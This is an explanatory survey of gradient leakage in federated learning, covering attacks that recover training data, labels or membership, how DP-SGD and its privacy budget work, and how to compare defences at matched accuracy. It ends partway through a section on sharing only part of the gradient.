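# Comparing privacy-preserving training schemes against gradient leakage at matched accuracy

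## What shared gradients reveal, and three attacks that use them

Gradient leakage is the exposure of private training data through the gradients that several parties share when they train a machine-learning model together. The parties might be hospitals that want a joint diagnostic model but may not pool their patient records, or phones whose owners would rather not upload everything they type. Each party keeps its data and sends out only a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error on that party's data. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a training photograph or sentence from its gradient. Until then, most people had treated gradients as safe to share.

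Many training schemes are designed to limit this leakage. Some add random noise to the gradient, as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) does. Others send only some of the gradient's entries, or only some of the model's parameters, and keep the rest private. Either way, the trained model usually loses some accuracy, so the cleanest way to compare schemes fairly is at matched accuracy, meaning at settings where their trained models do equally well on new data.

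### Training a model together

A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input such as an image and returns a class label such as "cat". Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a formula whose value is high when the model's answer is wrong and low when it is right. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the average loss on a small batch of examples. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, so the program moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Test accuracy is the share of examples held back from training that the finished model labels correctly.

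Federated learning spreads this procedure over many data owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A central server holds the model and starts each round by sending the current parameters to a random fraction of the participants. Each of them computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more examples, and applies the average to the model.

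In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is a single gradient. In the more common FedAvg, each participant takes several training steps on its own and returns the changed parameters. When a participant takes one step, the two are equivalent, because anyone who knows the starting parameters can subtract them and recover the gradient.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if the model's input is a list of the words in a message, the gradient is non-zero only for words that occur, so it reveals exactly which words the user typed.

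Most of this literature assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but stores and analyses everything received. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) place this attacker at the server, which may process each participant's update separately but may not change the model's architecture or send out rigged parameters. They say that without these restrictions the attack becomes nearly trivial.

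The curious party can also be another participant, who usually sees less. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant can get the sum of everyone's updates by comparing the joint model before and after a round. Subtracting their own update leaves the other participant's update if there are two participants, but only the sum of the other nine if there are ten.

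### Why one layer gives its input away

The leak is easiest to see in a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input. Each output is z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds one weight per input entry, and b is the bias, a single number. The error signal e is the rate at which the loss changes with z. Increasing a weight by some amount increases z by that amount times the matching entry of x, so the gradient for the weights is e times x. Increasing the bias by some amount increases z by that same amount, so the gradient for the bias is e.

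If the private input is x = (2, −1, 3) and e = 0.5, the participant sends a weight gradient of (1, −0.5, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The attacker divides the first by the second and recovers x exactly. This requires no search and works whenever e is not zero.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned early, in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, that sharing gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. They proposed encrypting the gradients, which preserves accuracy but adds computation and communication, so comparisons that trade accuracy against leakage mostly omit encryption. Geiping and colleagues later proved that the input to a fully connected layer can be computed from its gradients, whatever layers come before or after it. If a network has only such layers, the attacker can work back layer by layer to the original input.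 But most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. In these networks, the division recovers the features that reach the last layer, which still carry some information about the image.

Averaging gradients over a batch complicates the attack because it mixes the inputs. Suppose the participant averages over two examples, the one above and a second with input (0, 3, 1) and error signal 1.5. The averaged weight gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5) and the averaged bias gradient is 1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.5, 2, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule: the attacker gets a weighted sum of the inputs, and each example's weight is its error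 signal divided by the sum of all the error signals in the batch. If the inputs were photographs, the result would look like a double exposure in which the second picture dominates.

Mixing is weaker protection than it looks, because a layer has many outputs, and each mixes the same inputs in different proportions. Many networks also use ReLU, a rule that replaces negative outputs with zero. An example contributes nothing to the gradient of an output that ReLU sets to zero for it, so if only one example activates an output, that output's gradient reveals the whole example. *SPEAR* (2024) uses both facts to recover small batches exactly, even when the attacker follows the protocol. Diana and colleagues put its limit at about 25 examples, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with batch size.

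### Gradient matching

There is no such simple division for deeper networks with convolutional layers. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) uses a search instead, and most practical attacks since then descend from it. The attacker knows the model, so they can compute the gradient that any candidate image and label would produce. The attack starts with a dummy image x′ of random noise and a random dummy label y′. It keeps the model fixed and repeatedly adjusts x′ and y′ to minimise ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖², the squared distance between their gradient and the victim's gradient ∇W. As the gradients converge, the dummy image usually converges on the real one.

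Zhu and colleagues ran the search for 1,200 iterations on images from four standard collections, including handwritten digits and faces. The recovered pictures were almost identical to the originals. Their mean squared error was below 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that generated lookalikes. They also attacked BERT, a language model, and within 30 iterations recovered most of the words in three sentences from a conference website.

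Zhu and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured the attacker, though. The networks were untrained, with random weights. Because the search needs a smooth model, they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid function and removed the strides, the steps by which a convolutional network shrinks an image. Batches slowed the search because the same images in any order give the same gradient, so nothing steers the optimiser towards one order. Updating one dummy image at a time helped, but the attack still failed on batches larger than 8 or images larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

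Geiping and colleagues brought the attack closer to real use by matching only the direction of the gradient, since its length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They added a mild preference for smooth images and recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. Results varied widely between pictures. Two tench were clearly visible in the reconstructions, but the attack recovered almost nothing of a black swan.

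Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to current systems. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work that extends the attack to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to text from language models. But Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found image recovery improbable in modern, performance-tuned vision models, even from the gradient of a single image. They attacked five ImageNet architectures at full resolution, gave the attacker the correct labels, and recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T. Their conclusion applies to an honest server without a generative model trained on similar images. An attacker who has such a model may do considerably better.

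The uncertainty affected a pilot in Sweden, where two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patient information through such attacks, and Valadi and colleagues report that the pilot was not extended.

### Four attacks and a clash of names

A reconstruction attack, also called gradient inversion, recovers a training input such as an image from a shared gradient. The division and the matching search above are both examples.

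Label recovery aims only to find the class label of a training example, which is much easier. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities, one per class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class's score is the predicted probability for that class, with 1 subtracted if the class is correct. If the model assigns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to three classes and the first is correct, the three gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, and the sign carries over to the last layer's weight gradients, which every participant shares. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used this sign to recover labels with 100% accuracy on three datasets, compared with between 79% and 90% for the joint search of Zhu and colleagues. As the paper states it, the rule needs the gradient of a single example.

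Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. This can do harm without revealing any new content. For example, if a model was trained on the records of patients with one disease, membership discloses the diagnosis. Training pushes the gradient on each training record towards zero, and Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used this effect to tell members from non-members. Against a federated image classifier, a curious server that followed the protocol was right 79.2% of the time and a curious participant 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

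Participant tracing infers which participant a given record belongs to. In *Source Inference Attacks*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take a record known to be in the training data and attribute it to the participant whose local model has the lowest loss on it. The attack succeeded 67.1% of the time, against a 10% baseline, and worked better when the local models fit their own data more closely. In their example, several hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, and revealing which hospital a record came from could expose a patient from a high-risk region to discrimination.

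*Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2020) evaluates defences against three attacks that start from shared gradients, but uses names for two of them that have different meanings in other work. Its "membership attack" recovers labels. Its "tracing attack" tries to identify a record's owner by reconstructing images from each participant's gradients and comparing the record with them. The experiments divided 1,000 reconstructed images among ten simulated participants. Nasr and colleagues use "tracing" as another word for membership inference.

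| Term used from here on | What the attacker finds out | Fan and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | The training input itself | Reconstruction attack | Use the word for inferring attributes of records |
| Label recovery | The class label of a training example | Membership attack | Not covered |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Treat it as tracing | Tracing, or membership inference |
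| Participant tracing | Which participant holds a record | Tracing attack | Not covered |

In a footnote, Fan and colleagues equate their tracing attack with the membership inference of Melis and colleagues. This is roughly right with two participants, since a training record that is not the attacker's own must be the other party's. The two attacks differ when there are more participants, and Melis and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees only combined updates may learn something about the training data without being able to tell whose data it is.

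### Why a privacy figure needs an accuracy figure

As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, a mechanism can defeat any attack by distorting the gradients enough, but this makes the model worse. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy. Without any defence, their classifier reached 76.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.001, accuracy was 73.3% and the attack still worked. At 0.01 the attack failed, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. At 0.1 accuracy was 1% or less, no better than guessing at random.

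Reporting only that the last setting defeats reconstruction would be accurate but not useful. Reporting only that a scheme barely reduces accuracy is no more useful, since noise at 0.0001 kept accuracy at 75.6% but gave no protection. The settings a practitioner would care about lie somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01. Accuracy drops by 28 points over that range, and Zhu and colleagues report no measurements inside it. To show that another scheme is better than noise, one would have to tune both until their models reach the same test accuracy and then run the same attacks on each.

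## Adding noise: how differentially private training works and what its budget bounds

Zhu and colleagues found their threshold by running one attack at a handful of noise scales, so a better attack might still have worked at 0.01. Differential privacy (DP) instead gives a proven limit on what any attacker can learn about a single record, even with attacks that haven't been invented yet. The privacy budget, ε, expresses this limit as a number. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually a less accurate model. Most papers on private training report ε, but two training runs with the same ε can leave people exposed to quite different degrees.

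### The definition

Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let its output be everything the attacker gets to see, such as all the noisy gradients or only the final model. Take two datasets d and d′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

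Adding or removing one record cannot make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 50,000 records and δ = 0.001, that procedure would expose about 50 of them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), whose *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* gave DP-SGD its standard form, prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

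Under this definition, nothing an attacker computes from the output can weaken the guarantee, whatever else the attacker knows. If several procedures run on the same data, their combined budget is at most the sum of their individual budgets, so we can bound the total over thousands of training steps.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD makes training private by changing how the program computes each gradient. A step goes like this:

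1. The program puts each of the N training records in the batch with probability q = L/N, independently of the others. L is the expected batch size, and the actual size varies from step to step.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a chosen length C, the program scales it down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.6 stays as it is.
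3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. It divides the result by L and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, as in ordinary training.

The noise has to hide whether any one record was present. Clipping limits how far one record can shift the sum to at most C, so noise in proportion to C is enough. The useful signal grows with the number of records in the sum, while the noise stays the same.

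Suppose a model has a million parameters, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Each entry of the noise vector then has standard deviation 1, so the vector's length is about √1,000,000 = 1,000. Averaging the gradient divides this by the batch size, which leaves noise of length about 31 at a batch size of 32 and about 0.24 at 4,096. The signal is an average of vectors no longer than 1, so its length is at most 1, and usually less because the records' gradients partly cancel.

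Training can still make progress when the noise is 31 times as long as the signal, because the noise spreads over a million directions. The part of it that lies along the true gradient has a standard deviation of only 1/32, or about 0.03, of the signal's length. Each step therefore moves the model slightly in the right direction and much further in random ones. The random moves tend to cancel over many steps, though not completely, and the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

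### From one step to a whole training run

The batch size also changes ε, because it sets the sampling rate q, the probability that a training step uses any given image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so q is 0.00064 for a batch of 32 and 0.082 for a batch of 4,096, which is 128 times as high.

A program called a privacy accountant computes ε for the whole run by combining the privacy losses of all the steps. For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability with the record and its probability without it. The loss varies with the noise and is sometimes negative, so losses partly cancel over many steps. Adding up each step's worst case ignores this cancellation. Abadi and colleagues instead bound the moments of the loss, which are averages of its exponential. The logarithms of these moments add across steps, and the accountant converts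 the total into an ε for the chosen δ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, this method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gives 9.34 for the same training.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) quotes the rough formula ε ≈ q√(T·ln(1/δ))/σ, where T is the number of steps. It gives 0.85 for the example above, so it is not accurate enough to replace a privacy accountant, but it shows how ε scales, in that doubling σ halves ε and quadrupling T doubles it.

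Over the same number of passes through CIFAR-10, the larger batch has a q 128 times as high and takes 1/128 as many steps, so by this formula its ε is about 11 times as high. Matching the small batch's ε requires raising σ from 1 to about 11, which raises the noise on the averaged gradient from 0.24 to 2.8. That is still well below the small batch's 31, but the small-batch run takes 128 steps for every large-batch step, and its noise averaged over those steps is also about 2.8, so large batches would gain nothing if the formula were exact.

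Larger batches can help because they let a trainer avoid small values of σ, where the formula fails. In an example from *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), reducing σ by a factor of 2.6, from 1.3 to 0.5, increases the computed ε by a factor of more than 60, from 0.031 to 1.96. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 for the same number of passes. This helped in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, but not on EyePACS, a set of retina photographs about one sixth the size. Mokhtari and colleagues suspect that the smaller set left too few training steps.

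The reported privacy budget also depends on the accountant used to calculate it. For the run with σ = 0.5, one accountant gives 1.96 and another gives 3.43, and both are valid upper limits for the same trained model. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name their accountant, since switching to a tighter one can look like progress when the training has not changed.

### Who adds the noise, and whom it protects

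Abadi and colleagues describe training on data held in one place. In federated learning, either the server or the participants must add the noise. If the server adds it, the guarantee limits what the other participants and later users of the model can learn. It does not protect against a curious server, which has already received each update unprotected.

To protect against the server, each participant has to clip and add noise before uploading. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this arrangement. It reduces accuracy more than adding noise at the server does. If 100 participants each add noise with standard deviation σC, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 10σC, compared with σC if the server adds it once. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum, avoids most of this loss. Each participant can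 then add a tenth of the usual noise, because the server never sees any update alone. The guarantee then depends on the protocol working and on the other participants adding their share.

The unit of protection also varies. For Abadi and colleagues, it is one image with its label. A client-level guarantee covers everything one participant holds, so the participant clips its whole update to length C. With thousands of phones, the loss of accuracy can be acceptable. With ten hospitals, the noise has to hide a tenth of the total signal and also obscures most of the rest.

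A record-level budget gives weaker protection to anyone who contributed several records. Under pure ε-DP, where δ is zero, the budget for a group of k records is k times ε. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. Training on it at a record-level ε of 1 gives a patient with four X-rays an ε of 4. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record for another. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so the same training can have up to twice the ε under that definition.

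### Why σ = 0.1 means different things in different papers

In DP-SGD, σ is a multiplier. The noise on the sum is σ times C, which is then divided by the batch size. Other work uses σ for the noise itself, in the units of the gradient. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat gradient noise, clipping and DP-SGD as separate defences, and in all of them the noise has a fixed size that does not depend on C. The table shows how much noise σ = 0.1 adds to the averaged gradient of a million-parameter model at a batch size of 32.

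| How the paper defines the noise | Noise per entry | Length of the noise | Longest possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| σC added to the sum, C = 1 | 0.003 | 3.1 | 1 |
| σC added to the sum, C = 4 | 0.0125 | 12.5 | 4 |
| σC added to each record's gradient, C = 1 | 0.018 | 18 | 1 |
| σ added to the average, no clipping | 0.1 | 100 | No limit |

The largest noise is 32 times the smallest. *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives C = 4 as an example of a fixed clipping length. The noise at C = 4 is four times as large as at C = 1, but the ratio of noise to signal is the same. Reporting the variance instead of the standard deviation can also mislead readers, since a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1.

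The last row has a more basic problem, because it has no ε. If nothing limits the length of a gradient, one unusual record can produce a gradient that stands out through any fixed amount of noise. Zhu and colleagues tested their noise scales without such a limit, so no budget can be worked out for them. For a few simple models, a limit can be derived mathematically. Liu and colleagues derive a guarantee without clipping for a two-layer network with random weights, but the noise variance it needs grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, and they conclude that this would make the gradient useless.

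Clipping without noise also fails. For their two-layer network, Liu and colleagues found that attacks on clipped and unclipped gradients have the same error limit, because clipping changes only the gradient's length, not its direction. But clipping does make added noise more effective. If the original gradient is ten times longer than C, clipping makes noise of a fixed size ten times larger relative to the gradient.

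A method with "DP" in its name does not necessarily protect against gradient leakage. In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) attacked gradients from models trained with DP-SGD and with PDP-SGD, a variant based on regularisation (an extra penalty in the loss). DP-SGD greatly reduced the quality of the reconstructions but moderately lowered accuracy. PDP-SGD kept accuracy high but was ineffective against the attack.

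### What the budget means for membership inference

The definition turns directly into a limit on membership inference. Any attack of this kind comes down to a rule that accuses a record of being in the training data whenever the output falls in some set S. If the record really was in the data, the chance of an accusation is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

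TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the records the attacker does not accuse gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − FPR), and the lower of the two holds. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the highest possible TPR is:

| FPR | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 30% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes one non-member in a thousand for a member can correctly identify fewer than three members in a thousand. At ε = 8, the guarantee puts almost no limit on the attacker unless they mistake fewer than about one non-member in 3,000 for a member. If half the records tested are members, the attacker's accuracy can be at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, compared with 50% for guessing.

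The limits at ε = 8 cover an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and sees every noisy gradient. Few real attackers have nearly that much information, so the limits do not mean that attacks on such a model usually succeed.

The formula's bound is also loose, even for a single release with C = 1, σ = 1 and no random sampling. The attacker subtracts the known records' contributions and measures what is left along the direction of the target's gradient. The result follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if the target is absent and on 1 if the target is present with a gradient of length 1. To flag only 1% of non-members, the attacker has to set the threshold at 2.33, which a member exceeds 9% of the time. No other test does better at this FPR. But at δ = 10⁻⁵ this release has an ε of about 4.4, for which the formula allows a TPR of 80%.

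The gap arises because Gaussian noise satisfies a whole range of (ε, δ) pairs at once, and using only one pair loses the information in the others. Trainers usually pick an ε, often between 2 and 10, find the noise that achieves it, and then translate ε into attack risk. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) instead works directly with the full trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible share of missed members at every FPR. The trainer chooses a maximum TPR at a low FPR, such as 1%, and a search finds the smallest σ that guarantees it.

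Direct calibration reduced the noise needed for a given risk by up to half. Kulynych and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether sentences are positive or negative. At the same guaranteed risk, direct calibration allowed accuracy 18.3 percentage points higher than the standard method. This gain comes only from how the risk is calculated, so a comparison that translates ε into risk for one scheme and computes risk directly for another would wrongly attribute it to the schemes themselves.

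Some researchers set noise by the attacker's advantage, which is TPR minus FPR at the attacker's best threshold. Kulynych and colleagues show that this reduces the noise even further, by up to 3.5 times, but can weaken protection at low FPR, where it matters most. When the target is an advantage of 0.5, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 10% can be about 30 percentage points higher than under standard calibration. That is the worst case, and the increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise. They leave open which TPR and FPR a regulator should accept.

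### What the budget means for reconstruction

It takes less noise to stop an attacker recovering a photograph than to hide whether it was in the training set, because membership is a single yes or no and a photograph contains far more information. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) quantifies this for an attacker who knows the whole training set except one record and tries to recover that record from the trained model. If the best guess made without looking at the model succeeds with probability κ, then under pure ε-DP, looking at the model can raise that probability to at most κ·e^ε.

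The protection depends heavily on how much the attacker knew beforehand. Hayes and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the four digits on a licence plate in a training image. There are 10,000 possibilities, so κ is 0.0001. The attacker's chance of success stays below 0.03% at ε = 1, but the limit rises to 30% at ε = 8, which is weak protection. An attacker who wants the whole image starts from a far smaller κ. Balle and colleagues consider a record of d numbers about which the attacker knows only that its length is at most 1. If all such records are equally likely, a blind guess lands within distance 0.5 of the truth with probability 0.5^d. The limit therefore reaches 100% only at an ε of about 2,100 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 540 for an MNIST handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels.

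Experiments give ε values of similar magnitude. Hayes and colleagues gave a gradient-matching attacker every noisy gradient, all the other training records and the model's starting parameters. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These results agree with the calculation partly by luck, since the distance of 0.5 is arbitrary and real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible images.

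If only reconstruction matters, a trainer can use much less noise. Hayes and colleagues give the example of social networks, where membership is often public but private photos are not. Less noise can improve accuracy considerably. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and reached 61.9% accuracy at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without DP.

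This argument relies on the attacker knowing little about the target. Hayes and colleagues also tested an attacker with a shortlist of ten candidate images, one of them the real target. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records, compares the remainder with the clipped gradient each candidate would produce, and picks the best match. This attack came very close to the theoretical limit, so the real protection was barely better than the guarantee. Balle and colleagues prove the extreme case, that a procedure strong enough to stop exact reconstruction for every possible shortlist of two must satisfy DP. A large ε protects photographs against an attacker who starts from random noise, but it may protect very little against one who already has a few likely photographs.

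Liu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that DP can be stricter than necessary. In their example, a linear network with a squared-error loss, the gradient reveals only the sum of the inputs. No finite ε applies, because one record can change the sum by any amount, yet nobody can separate two images from their sum without some prior knowledge. They add that an attacker in federated learning does not normally know all the other records in the batch. Both points are fair, but prior knowledge is a large exception when the inputs are photographs, because an attacker knows roughly what a photograph should look like.

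Even against a fixed attacker, ε does not determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues kept ε at 4, δ at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, and varied the sampling rate q, adjusting σ each time to keep the budget the same. With ten candidates, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. At q = 0.01, the upper limit on reconstruction was about 20%, and their attack reached about 15%. At q = 0.99, the limit was about 35%, and the attack reached about 32%. The simple formula κ·e^ε, where κ is the success rate of random guessing, does not distinguish these runs because it exceeds 100% at this budget. A results table that listed only ε would also hide the difference, so a fair comparison needs σ, q and the number of steps as well.

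ε also leaves out when the noise is added during training. Wei and Liu found that DP training with constant noise could remain vulnerable to gradient leakage unless the trainer chose the parameters carefully. They propose adding more noise in early rounds and less in later ones, and report better accuracy and resistance to attacks than with constant noise.

### The random sampling that the proof assumes

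The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch at random, independently of the others. Most training programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order, because hardware runs faster when every batch has the same shape. Abadi and colleagues said that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later papers did the same.

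Chua and colleagues showed that the difference in ε between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Training in a fixed order gives almost exactly the second figure. For membership inference at an FPR of 0.1%, the reported budget limits the TPR to at most about 0.7%, but the real budget gives no useful limit. Raising σ to 1.3 lowers the two values of ε to 0.031 and 0.26, which still leaves a gap.

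The reason is that shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch per pass. An attacker who knows the other records can use all 10,000 noisy sums, because the batches without the target help identify the one that contains it. With Poisson sampling, a record has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a pass and may appear more than once, so the other batches give no information about where it is.

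*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) again found substantial privacy gaps between shuffling and Poisson sampling when training makes many passes over the data. It also described a way to do true Poisson sampling on large datasets using many machines in parallel. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) attacked models trained with shuffling and found that, with a worst-case attacker, the measured leakage was higher than the budget calculated under the Poisson assumption.

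*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that, even with Poisson sampling, DP-SGD cannot combine a σ below a certain threshold with a trade-off curve close to perfect privacy against the worst-case attacker that DP assumes. The limit for the other kind of sampling differs only by a constant factor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on judging claims of differential privacy partly because programs do not always match their proofs. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the factors to check in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working systems. In announcing the document, NIST gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database.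 Without common standards, a buyer has little basis for judging such a promise.

### How accurate private models are now

Mokhtari and colleagues ask whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2, a question with no general answer. They propose that researchers report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, with δ set to the largest power of ten no greater than 1 divided by the number of training records. They also want researchers to state what public data they used for each result, because this affects accuracy more than almost anything else.

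Private training from scratch, with no public data, still lowers accuracy substantially. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (July 2026) takes its DP-SGD benchmark for CIFAR-10, 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1, from a 2022 result. Mokhtari and colleagues reached 69.2% at ε = 3 with a small network on top of ScatterNet features, which come from fixed mathematical filters and so use none of the privacy budget. On the larger ImageNet dataset, *DiSK* (2024) reports a new best result for private training from scratch. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a signal from noisy measurements, to recover a better gradient from the noisy ones.

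The July 2026 paper's own method reaches 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε of 1, more than 26 points above DP-SGD. The two results are not directly comparable, because the method protects only the images, while DP-SGD protects the images and their labels. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who recovers labels. The paper states this difference plainly, but a table listing only ε and accuracy would hide it.

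Pretraining on public data can remove almost all of the accuracy loss from private training. DeepMind (2022) reported 86.7% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 after privately fine-tuning a model pretrained on a different dataset, close to the best non-private results of the time. In tests by Mokhtari and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet and privately fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 94.7% at ε = 1. But both datasets contain everyday photographs, so much of what the model needed came from the public images. A model trained on large collections of internet images can classify CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without using any CIFAR-10 training images, which means a privacy budget of zero.

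Medical images are a harder test and closer to the cases where people would want DP. Mokhtari and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50%. On the EyePACS retina images, a network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 69.3% at ε = 1, 80.8% at ε = 8 and 83.6% without DP. The same kind of network trained from scratch scored 55.5% at ε = 1. Several techniques that reliably improved private training on CIFAR-10, such as using several altered copies of each image, gave mixed results or reduced performance on the medical sets.

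For language models, the largest question is which data the guarantee covers. Developers often apply DP only during fine-tuning, after the model has trained on huge amounts of web text without protection. *VaultGemma* (2025) argues that this gives a false sense of security, because the model may have memorised personal details before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning does not erase them. It presents a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP from the start, on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models.

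These accuracy figures vary from run to run, because DP adds random noise on top of the usual randomness of training. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) found that the variation is often substantial and that a single lucky run can mislead. Averaging over more runs would help, but private training is slow, so researchers tend to do only a few. Mokhtari and colleagues used three, and the standard deviation of their fine-tuned EyePACS score at ε = 1 was 1.1 points. Two schemes whose accuracies differ by a point may therefore be equally accurate, and a trainer who tunes one scheme to match another's accuracy needs several runs of each to confirm the match.

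## Sharing only part of the gradient or of the model

DP-SGD adds noise to every entry of the gradient, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters. In selective sharing, participants instead send only some entries of the gradient, choosing a new set each round, or keep whole parts of the model private, usually without adding noise. Both methods often lose little accuracy, but their protection is harder to establish because an attacker sometimes needs very few numbers.

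### Sending a few entries

Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, proposed a scheme of this kind a year before McMahan and colleagues named federated learning. Their starting point was that, at any moment in training, a few parameters change much more than the rest. Each participant trains on its own schedule and repeats these steps:

1. It downloads some or all of the server's parameters and overwrites its own copies.
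2. It trains for one pass over its own data.
3. It subtracts each parameter's old value from its new one. Shokri and Shmatikov call the resulting list the gradient, although it sums up many training steps.
4. It picks the changes to upload, up to a fixed fraction of all parameters. It takes either the largest ones or a random selection of those above a threshold.
5. It cuts the chosen values to a fixed range, adds random noise if the participants want it, and uploads them.

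The server adds each uploaded change to its own copy of that parameter. It also counts how often each parameter changes, so that participants who download only part of the model get the parameters that change most often.

The table gives the best accuracy of a small convolutional network on two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View).

| Parameters updated at each step | MNIST | SVHN |
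|---|---|---|
| All | 99.17% | 92.99% |
| 10% | 99.14% | 93.12% |
| 1% | 98.71% | 89.86% |
| 0.1% | 96.45% | 74.81% |
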